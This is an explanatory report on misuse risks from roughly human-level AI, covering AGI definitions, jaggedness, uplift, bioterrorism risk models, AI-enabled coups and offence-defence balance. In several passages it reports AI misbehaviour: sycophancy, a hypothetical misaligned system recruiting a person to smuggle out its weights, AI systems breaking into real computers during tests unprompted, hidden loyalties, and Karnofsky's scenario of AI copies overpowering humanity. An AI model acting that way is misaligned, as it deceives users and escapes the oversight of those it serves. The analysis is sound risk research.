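# Misuse Risks from AI Systems with Roughly Human-Level General Capability

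## What "roughly human-level" AI and misuse mean

Near-human AI has roughly the same general ability as a person, though it may be far better or far worse than people at particular tasks. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system, such as fraud, a break-in to a computer network or, at the extreme, an attack with a biological weapon. AI companies and governments try to judge how much these systems add to what a criminal or a hostile state could do without them. "Human-level" is a common yardstick in that discussion, but people mean several different things by it.

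### Definitions of human-level AI

Most writers call human-level AI artificial general intelligence (AGI). Much of the recent work starts from a grading scheme by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with "Levels of AGI", which rate a system by depth, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and breadth, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

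In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed a scale that rates AI systems against human performance. A system is Emerging if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th, Exceptional at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The paper rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as Emerging but general. A general rating sets a minimum for most non-physical tasks, so a Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most of them but may be Superhuman on some. "Competent" is therefore probably the closest of these labels to near-human AI.

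Morris and colleagues declined to say what percentage of tasks counts as "most", beyond guessing that it would be very high but below 100. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the levels treat breadth as a yes-or-no matter, and proposed five degrees of it instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, credits the levels with making it harder to change the standard for AGI as systems improve. It also notes that nobody has settled how the levels or the tests behind them should change over time, and that those decisions remain tied to the company that wrote the scheme. That would be a weakness if a developer's safety duties came to depend on the rating.

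*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) borrows from intelligence testing instead. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, weighted equally, including mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from over a century of test data. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

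Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also distinguish AGI from several strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on energy grids or financial systems. A system could therefore be misused to catastrophic effect even if it scored well below an educated adult.

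OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like the focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it. They object that some parts of intelligence have no clear economic value, and that a system produces economic value only once it is deployed, which law or custom may prevent. They also place OpenAI's threshold at about their Exceptional level, two levels above Competent, so two people can use "AGI" to mean quite different systems.

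The word "most" in the charter is awkward for misuse because an attacker doesn't need a system that can do most economically valuable work. A system could excel at programming and laboratory biology, which are both paid occupations, while performing worse than people across the rest of the economy.

### Compared with whom?

All of these definitions depend on comparing the system with a group of people, and the choice of group can completely change the result. Suppose that one adult in a hundred can program, and that a system programs better than exactly half of those who can. The system is at the 50th percentile of programmers, which makes it Competent, but it is at the 99.5th percentile of all adults, because only one adult in two hundred programs better. It is still worse than the best programmer alive.

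The published definitions differ on which adults to compare the system with. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from the same laboratory, uses a broader group. It would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then chart the system's percentile on ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. In the paper's terms, a system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in it. A system below the median on even one has a significant weakness, however good it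 is at the other nine.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "well-educated adult" to mean someone highly proficient in every tested ability, which is a higher bar than having a college degree. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is stricter still, requiring AI to outperform the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI at all, addresses the confusion by dividing the term into three levels: "weak" AGI performs at the average human level, "partial" AGI performs most tasks at expert level, and "full" AGI does roughly all intellectual work at or beyond expert level without supervision.

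There is a good case for safety assessments to compare a system with both experts and ordinary adults. The comparison with experts shows how difficult a job the system can handle. The comparison with ordinary adults gives some idea of how many people would gain an ability they lack. For example, a system that equals the median virologist looks unremarkable to virologists, but it could give almost everyone else an ability they don't have.

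### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is unevenness in an AI system's abilities compared with the human pattern. People are uneven too, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, treat a system as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human distribution, even if it is better or worse than people by a constant margin. They propose an index that reduces the unevenness to one number, though the underlying profile of abilities is more informative. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the average of human experts in competition mathematics and about one below the human average on visual puzzles.

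A capability peak is a field in which a system performs much better than its general level. A system's capability floor is the level it reaches across nearly all tasks. The 2023 levels roughly measure the floor and leave the peaks out of the headline rating. A system can therefore be human-level on average and still have a capability profile that no human has, as Morris and colleagues stress in their 2026 paper.

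The failures can look odd because AI systems sometimes fail at simple tasks while succeeding at hard ones. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image and to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work.

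### Misuse and the other kinds of risk

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), sorts the dangers of AI into four areas according to what a developer could do about them.

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally has the system cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A fraudster who uses AI to imitate somebody's voice on a scam call is an everyday case.
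- **Misalignment:** the system acts in ways that it knows its developer did not intend. A chatbot that praises a weak argument because the user said they liked it is a mild example, which researchers call sycophancy.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. One AI system took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested glue to keep the cheese on a pizza.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. AI companions that gradually draw people away from human relationships belong here.

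Shah and colleagues use the word "know" very broadly. In their sense, a system knows something if the reason for its behaviour lies in the system or its training, whether or not it could state that reason. Sycophancy counts as knowing behaviour because the people who rated answers during training tended to reward agreement with their own views. By contrast, a system that jokes about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral has made a mistake, since nobody told it about the funeral.

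The four areas overlap. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its own weights out of the company. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.) This is both misuse and misalignment, and they would sensibly apply the defences for both. Because of such overlap, nobody can divide the total danger into four shares that add up to 100%.

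The phrase "against the developer's wishes" also fits some cases better than others. It describes a customer who abuses a commercial chatbot, but it fits badly when a government builds a system to attack its neighbours, or when the people running an AI company use its product for their own ends. Both are misuse under the plainer definition, harm that a person deliberately causes with AI, and an estimate of the danger from misuse has to include them.

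Of the four areas, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and only on harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They set mistakes aside partly because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm, given ordinary safety engineering. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy and a developer alone can do little about them, so their priorities shouldn't be read as a ranking of all four areas. Bengio and colleagues instead divide the field into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They count unreliable systems and loss of human control as malfunctions. Both schemes give deliberate harm by people its own category.

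### Uplift, agents and threat actors

A system's capability is different from its uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources available to them, such as the internet. A capable model provides close to zero uplift if it gives an accurate answer that any search engine would also have turned up. Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving people a difficult task, letting only some of them use AI, and comparing the results. When the real task would be too dangerous or unethical to attempt, researchers have to use a harmless substitute and argue that success at the substitute predicts success at the real task.

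An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It can do some of the work that a chatbot would only describe to the user. A highly capable system is not necessarily an agent. In 2023, Morris and colleagues treated autonomy as a separate scale, running from AI as a tool that the user fully controls to AI that acts on its own. They argued that greater ability makes more autonomy possible but not inevitable. The difference between chatbots and agents matters considerably for misuse, because a person who directs many agents has less need for human accomplices.

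A threat actor is a person, group or state that tries to cause harm. A lone individual may have little besides a motive, and the usual worry is that AI could supply the missing expertise, for instance by coaching an amateur through work that normally takes training. Criminal groups already have members and methods, so they presumably gain more from doing the same things faster and at lower cost. States employ their own experts. Some can also build their own AI, so the safeguards on commercial systems, such as refusals and account monitoring, hardly affect them. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers with links to states were already using general-purpose AI in their cyber operations by late 2025.

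Insiders at AI companies receive less attention, perhaps because there are few of them. But an insider may be able to access a model before its safeguards are in place, or copy its weights, and anyone with the weights can often remove the safeguards with a little more training. Shah and colleagues therefore want to limit how many people can access the weights without someone else's approval.

### AI in December 2026

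"Roughly human-level" no longer describes the strongest systems well. The evidence in the report by Bengio and colleagues stops before December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. A year later, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, AI has gone from winning gold medals in a school competition to settling famous open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about the limits of computation, which Scott Aaronson (October 2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. AI still has weaknesses, however. Sarah Wang (November 2026) found in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the best public models, did worse than chance at picking which of two AI safety proposals experts preferred. The phrase therefore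 describes a system's overall level, and the system may still exceed people at particular tasks. In 2025, Shah and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to systems passing the human level in general. They noted that even systems with only present human abilities could achieve things that people do not, if many copies ran at high speed.

How much of the danger from near-human AI comes from people who deliberately use it to do harm? And how do these systems' uneven abilities affect a safety assessment based only on whether AI is "human-level"?

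## Arguments for and against misuse as the main danger

The core argument for misuse as the main danger from near-human AI is that a malicious user can supply what the system lacks. To cause a catastrophe on its own, a system would need a harmful goal and enough skill at every step of a long plan. A malicious user provides the goal and can do whatever the system does badly, such as handling equipment, renting premises or noticing that an answer makes no sense. A weakness that would stop the system acting alone might take a determined user no more than an afternoon to work around.

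Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw a similar contrast. They argue that an AI system would need more than capability to threaten humanity on its own. Their other conditions include autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. People, however, can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy, even one that works exactly as its developer intended. They also insist that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't establish the other steps. People arguing about misuse often need that reminder, because it is much easier to show that a chatbot knows some virology than that anybody could, or would, use it to start an epidemic.

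### Skill and malice

Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and few people have had both. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the two may even be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers, and most people who do want to lack the ability.

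Few people have had both specialist skills and a motive to murder. The exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei notes that neither used a contagious agent, and thinks that even they weren't able to. AI could give specialist skills to people who already have the motive. Amodei worries that it could provide secret information, and also that it could guide an ordinary person through a long process and work out what went wrong when a step fails, much as technical support does for people with computer trouble.

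The "powerful AI" in Amodei's essay is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, far above human level. But the argument requires only a system that can coach amateurs as well as a competent specialist could.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who gain the ability may not use it. A biological attack could easily infect the attacker, can't easily single out particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months of careful work, and most disturbed individuals lack the patience for that. Amodei replies that ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, have shown plenty of patience, and that even a very rare motive has to appear only once. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk across millions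 of people over a few years. This is a reasonable answer, but the same could be said of any motive, so the size of the risk depends heavily on how rare this one is.

### How AI could weaken existing protections

Societies already prevent most attempts at mass harm. Police intercept some attackers, and the prospect of prison deters many others. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind describe four ways in which AI could weaken these protections.

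The most obvious way AI could make misuse more dangerous is by giving its users weapons expertise and a large workforce, so that more people could do severe harm and each of them could do more of it. AI could also help attackers avoid surveillance, and people who expect to get away with a crime have less reason to hold back. It could disrupt defences because laws, norms and monitoring take time to adapt to new technology. Finally, a person who can automate actions in the real world depends less on other people, so one attacker might in future be able to use a fleet of cars as weapons instead of a single car.

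Harder detection is the least certain of these, because the police can use AI too, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The disruption of defences should be temporary, although defenders might never catch up if a new generation of AI arrived every few months. Automation looks more lasting. It can remove the need for accomplices, who are one of a plot's main weaknesses because they lose their nerve, quarrel and talk to the police.

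Automation matters so much because copies of an AI system are cheap and fast. A thousand copies of a system with ordinary human abilities, running day and night at ten times human speed, would do as much work each day as 30,000 people working eight hours each. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) suggests that one motivated person with AI could accomplish what used to take teams of experts and significant resources. This is more plausible for work on a computer than for work in a laboratory, where cells grow at their own pace and one attacker can do only so much by hand. The copies also cost money to run, and a commercial provider might notice a customer who uses thousands of them for attacks. A person who runs an open-weight model on private machines avoids that scrutiny.

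### The risk-chain model

The extra danger could come from amateurs or from people who were already powerful. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model of biological risk to compare the two groups. An attack is a chain of N steps from intention to event, and the attacker must pass every step. Power follows a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. An actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest to close to one for the strongest, with a steep climb in between. The steps are independent, so the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step, or p^N if every step has the same chance p.

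The number of steps in an attack affects whether it is more likely to come from a strong or a weak actor. As a hypothetical example, suppose a strong actor passes each step 95% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, there are 20 weak actors for every strong one, and all are equally likely to try. With six steps, the strong actor succeeds about 74% of the time and each weak actor less than 2%, so a successful attack is more than twice as likely to come from the strong actor as from all 20 weak ones combined. With two steps, the success rates are about 90% and 25%, and a successful attack is more than five times as likely to come from one of the weak actors as from the strong one.

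*Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same general result, that the expected perpetrator is a powerful actor but weaker actors can quickly become more likely perpetrators as the number of required steps falls. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on every actor. AI would therefore shift the danger towards amateurs if it removed several steps or made them easy, but it would change much less if it helped with every step except the hardest.

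Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one stage in developing a new biological agent is vastly harder than the others, and that neither AI nor better biotechnology does much to ease it, because the difficulty lies in collecting data from the outside world. On this view, only a well-funded group that set out to do harm could manage it. Montague therefore wants governments to look for the large footprint of such a programme, and worry less about restricting what thousands of ordinary scientists can use.

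If that is right, AI advice for amateurs adds little to the risk of the worst outcomes. However, the argument is about novel agents. Montague expects existing vaccines, tests and experience to make a known disease such as smallpox much easier to contain, but an outbreak could still kill many people before it was contained.

### A count of possible attackers

Nobody has measured the numbers in this example, but they illustrate how spreading a dangerous skill could increase risk. Suppose that 30,000 people have the skill and that one in a million of them tries to do harm with it each year. That gives 0.03 attempts a year, or about one every 33 years. If AI extends a weaker form of the skill to 30 million people who are just as willing to do harm, they would make 30 attempts a year. Even if each attempt were only a hundredth as likely to succeed, the newcomers would pose ten times the risk that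 the experts do.

The conclusion is very sensitive to the assumptions about the newcomers:

| Willingness, compared with experts | Chance of success per attempt, compared with experts | Attempts a year | Risk, compared with that from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1/100 | 30 | 10 times |
| Same | 1/1,000 | 30 | Equal |
| One-tenth | 1/100 | 3 | Equal |
| One-hundredth | 1/100 | 0.3 | One-tenth |
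| Ten times | 1/100 | 300 | 100 times |

The newcomers outnumber the experts by a thousand to one, so they pose as much risk as the experts if each is one-thousandth as likely to try to cause harm and succeed. This would be true if, for example, they were a tenth as willing to try and a hundredth as likely to succeed when they did. Their risk adds to that of the experts, whom AI might also make more dangerous.

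*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that about 89,000 people could start an epidemic today, working alone or in a very small group. The number rises to 981,000 in a scenario where AI helps substantially with both laboratory work and planning, and nobody adds new protections. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Six subject experts and five accomplished forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. These are best guesses and very uncertain, with Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance in the AI scenario running from 0.15% to 13%.

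Righetti puts willingness well below one in a million. About 0.3 in a million biology PhDs would attempt an attack in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. With AI, the latter figure rises to 0.06. Righetti also assumes that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. These figures imply very roughly one serious attack every two decades in the AI scenario, which is far below 30 attempts a year but still several times the rate without AI.

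Righetti and Amodei seem to disagree. Amodei suspects that skilled people are less inclined to mass murder than others, while Righetti assumes biologists are ten times as likely to try as other graduates. They may both be right, because Righetti is estimating how many people would choose this method, and a biologist is presumably more likely to think of it. If so, it matters whether AI would also give people the idea. Righetti allows for only a doubling of willingness among people without biology doctorates, and a larger effect would raise the risk proportionally.

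### What the rarity of past attacks implies

Biological attacks have been rare, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes discussions among Swiss life scientists, most of whom rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats. Some said that the tools of molecular biology had been available for years, yet there had been only one large-scale misuse of research, the anthrax letters of 2001. By contrast, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of attacks mostly to technical difficulty. Its author believes that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

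The record alone can't easily settle this. In the illustrative example, 30,000 people with a willingness of one in a million would be expected to make 0.9 attempts in 30 years, with about a 40% chance of none. Thirty years without an attempt are therefore quite compatible with either that willingness or zero. If 30 million people had held the skill throughout, the same willingness would have produced about 900 attempts, and a record of no attempts would rule it out. So the rarity of attacks is reassuring only to the extent that many people could already have carried one out. With Righetti's 89,000 capable people, the expected number of attempts is 2.7 and the chance of none is about 7%, which is modest evidence that willingness is below one in a million. That evidence would be weaker if fewer people had the skill 30 years ago, as seems likely.

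The size of past attacks gives another way to estimate the risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes one biological attack a year and uses earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times less likely. If that pattern held for even the largest attacks, one that killed at least a million people would happen about once in a thousand years. This is close to Righetti's estimate for the world without AI, although the two methods have little in common. However, the estimate extends the pattern to death tolls that no terrorist attack has ever reached. It also leaves out AI, so it is a better guide to the risk before AI than to how much AI will add.

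### Misuse by the powerful

Lone attackers get most of the attention in debates about biology, perhaps too much. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Cassidy Nelson (who co-wrote the risk-chain paper) and Rebecca Hersman (a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency), who warn that the focus on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves threats from states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* considers terrorists and rogue states less likely to have AI capable of creating new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and major governments are the most likely to control it. Terrorists might still steal a model, defeat its safeguards or use an open-weight one.

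Powerful people could also use AI to take or keep political power. Amodei thinks this is probably substantially more worrying than destruction by individuals and small groups. Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. The hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because soldiers would not storm the parliament building. AI could remove this check. Amodei describes drones that follow every citizen, systems that read all electronic communications to find dissenters, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and an AI strategist to coordinate everything.

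Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), emphasising three dangers. A head of state or chief executive could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which would spread to the armed forces and ministries that adopted the model. A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They recommend that developers and governments forbid AI systems from assisting coups, audit models for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several independent bodies.

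Exclusive access matters most when AI surpasses the best human experts, but personal loyalty would be dangerous at a much lower level of ability. An AI system could replace a soldier without being cleverer than the soldier, as long as it obeyed. Replacing soldiers also takes robots, though, and armies tend to buy equipment slowly. Replacing censors, clerks and intelligence analysts takes only software, so near-human AI could probably help an existing dictatorship strengthen its control well before it could help a small group overthrow a democracy.

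The main objection is that a would-be dictator won't be the only one with AI. Courts, opposition parties, rival agencies and foreign governments could use it to uncover or resist a plot. This offers real protection if many institutions have systems of similar quality, but little if a single company or ministry is far ahead. Ordinary safeguards such as refusals and monitoring help little, because the plotters may be the people who control them.

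Misuse of this kind may also be hard to separate from misalignment. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people attempting such a coup would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, without enough human helpers to keep the systems in check. This would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself.

### Danger without a malicious user

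Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity without any malicious user. Training a system takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies could make money, break into computers, recruit human helpers and set up a base that people couldn't easily shut down. If they shared an aim that conflicted with human interests, the threat would be similar to that from a large, hostile nation that had suddenly appeared.

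This argument is about what the systems could do, and we need a separate reason to think they would do it. Amodei is sceptical of the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because its proponents treat a vague conceptual argument as proof, and AI behaviour has repeatedly differed from what people predicted. But he accepts a more moderate version, in which training produces many kinds of strange behaviour, some of it will be persistent and destructive, and in a sufficiently capable system that could be catastrophic. AI systems have already broken into real companies' computers during tests without anyone telling them to attack a real target, so harm doesn't require a malicious user.

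Copies of a near-human model also share the same weaknesses, which Karnofsky's comparison with a nation tends to hide because a nation's people have different strengths. If the model fails at some essential task, a hundred million copies of it will fail too. Karnofsky's best reply is that such a large workforce could look for ways round the problem, such as paying people to do the task or working on better AI.

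Several hundred million AI copies would be as formidable under a general or a company chief as they would be acting on their own, and that person would supply the common purpose that Karnofsky has to assume. For AI near the human level, the argument from the number of copies therefore supports worry about powerful users at least as strongly as worry about misaligned AI. The balance should shift towards misalignment as systems become more reliable and depend less on people to cover their weaknesses.

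### Defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to misuse AI, as they misuse other technologies, but doubt that training models to refuse is a dependable answer. The harm often depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email may read like any other business message, and the attacker can add the malicious link afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences at later stages of an attack, for example in email filters, browsers and operating systems. On this view, the state of those defences matters more than whether a model has reached human-level capability.

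Narayanan and Kapoor are surely right about phishing, and probably about most fraud. In biology, the same reasoning would have the companies that make genetic material to order screen their customers' requests, but many of them don't do this well. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and when he wrote, no US federal rule required providers to screen orders. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is a reason to fix the screening, which would also stop attackers who don't use AI. Amodei supports compulsory screening too, but as an addition to safeguards on AI.

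Email filters improved because attackers sent enormous numbers of messages, defenders saw which ones got through, and no single failure was a disaster. Nobody can improve defences against pandemics that way. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore strongest for common crimes that do limited damage and weakest for rare events that could kill millions.

### When defenders have the same tools

Others reply that defenders get AI as well. Whether this cancels the danger of misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. The balance can change as the tools improve. Suppose an attacker and a defender search the same program for flaws, and each independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker benefits only from flaws that the defender has missed, so the chance that a given flaw is useful to the attacker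 is p(1 − p). That is 9% if p is 0.1, 25% if p is 0.5, and 9% again if p is 0.9. If both sides improve equally, the attacker therefore benefits at first and the defender later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found this pattern in simple models of cyberattacks and ground invasions in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019).

The example assumes that defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it. But a hospital remains vulnerable until it installs the repair, and publishing the repair may show attackers where to look. Defenders therefore need to be fast as well as thorough, and Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to patch critical infrastructure rapidly. Amodei also sees some hope that investment in cyber defence could keep up with AI attacks or even overtake them. He worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks, partly for this reason and partly because cyberattacks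 are much less likely to kill people.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against, and defenders may not be helped enough by having the same tools as attackers. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop vaccines and treatments, and get very large numbers of people to use them. Amodei favours work on early detection, air disinfection and faster vaccines, and thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. Until it does, he expects much of the damage to come before any response is possible, so most protection has to work before an attack begins.

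## How uneven ability changes a risk assessment

Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so an average is a fair summary of a person. Someone who can follow a university chemistry course can nearly always plan a week's work and notice when a recipe has gone wrong. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, observed in 2024 that AI doesn't follow this pattern and that people can't always tell in advance where it will fail. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, which reports his remark, also says that several chatbots recommended walking when a Sri Lankan engineer, who needed to take a car to a repair shop 50 metres away, asked whether to walk or drive.

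An assessor can infer little about any particular dangerous ability from an AI system's average ability across skills. Suppose a system matches the median person at all of the roughly 14,000 skills in the European Commission's catalogue of occupations, then improves to the 99.9th percentile at ten of them, all useful for making weapons. Its average moves from the 50th percentile to about the 50.04th.

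Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, argues that judging a system by its weakest abilities is closer to incautious than cautious, even though it looks like the safer approach. If a system is very uneven, its best abilities will be far beyond the human level by the time its worst ones reach it. A warning triggered only when AI matches people at everything would therefore come late. A missing ability is reassuring only if a person would need it from the system to do harm, or if the system would need it to do harm by itself. The lack of a sense of humour, for example, would not stop a system from helping someone break into a bank.

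### The jaggedness index

In their 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues measure each of a system's abilities against the spread of human scores. For each test, they calculate z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the system's score, μ is the human average, and σ is the human standard deviation. The value of z is the number of standard deviations by which the system scores above or below the average person. They then clip z at a limit C. If C is 3, for example, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The list of clipped scores is the system's jaggedness profile.

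The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the scores in that profile. For N abilities with scores z and mean score m, J = √(Σ(z − m)²/N). A smooth system has a J of zero, however far above or below human level it is.

The paper's worked example uses two tests. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so z = (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, so z = −1.02. With only two abilities, J is half the distance between the two z-scores.

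| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model scored higher than the older one on both tests, but J fell by about 0.6 because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics, which made the model's abilities more even. A criminal who found a use for either ability in the old model could do at least as much with the new one, so a lower J does not mean that a model is safer. J also does not depend on which ability stands out, so a peak in poetry raises it as much as an equal peak in virology.

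Clipping causes a different problem. Morris and colleagues clip the scores so that one extreme ability, or a task that no human can do, doesn't outweigh the rest. They concede that the limit, C, is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th human percentile, which is about 2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations above the human mean. Clipping is sensible for telling office workers how far to trust a chatbot, but it discards some of the most important information about misuse. A system three standard deviations above the human mean at finding software flaws gets the same score, or nearly the same, as one that is ten above it.

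The tests can set an even lower ceiling. The AIME has 15 questions, and a perfect paper gives a z of 2.50, so a system that can settle famous conjectures scores no higher than one that is very good at school competitions. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives a z of only 1.57. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached 98.5% on that test. A system with full marks on both tests would have a J of 0.47, which would reflect the tests' different ceilings more than any unevenness in the system's abilities.

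Even the full profile helps only if it includes the dangerous skills. Morris and colleagues describe three things a profile could list: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, and the tasks people use AI for. Practical skills seem the best fit for assessing misuse, because a high score for reasoning is hard to translate into a risk, and a list based on current use would miss whatever criminals haven't tried yet.

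### A project with five steps

The profile shows what a system can do alone, but misuse also involves a person. Coey offers a simple way to combine their abilities, based on economists' "O-ring" models. In these models, one badly done task ruins the whole effort, so the models multiply the results of each task to get the total output. If the person and the system can divide the work freely, each task goes to whichever of them is better at it.

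The table uses invented figures for a project with five independent steps, all of which must succeed, as in Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain. A novice is good at the first and fourth steps, poor at the second and third, and has a 50% chance of succeeding at the fifth. An AI system is excellent at the first three steps and very bad at the last two. The table also includes an "even" AI that has the same average as the uneven one but is equally good at every step.

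| Who does the work | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Average | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.6% |
| Uneven AI alone | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.4% |
| Novice with uneven AI | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 38% |
| Even AI alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 7.8% |
| Novice with even AI | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 17% |

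The novice and the uneven AI have similar average ability, and each would almost certainly fail alone. Together they succeed 38% of the time, because each is strong where the other is weak. Testing the AI alone would give a success rate of 0.4%, which doesn't reflect how often the pair succeeds.

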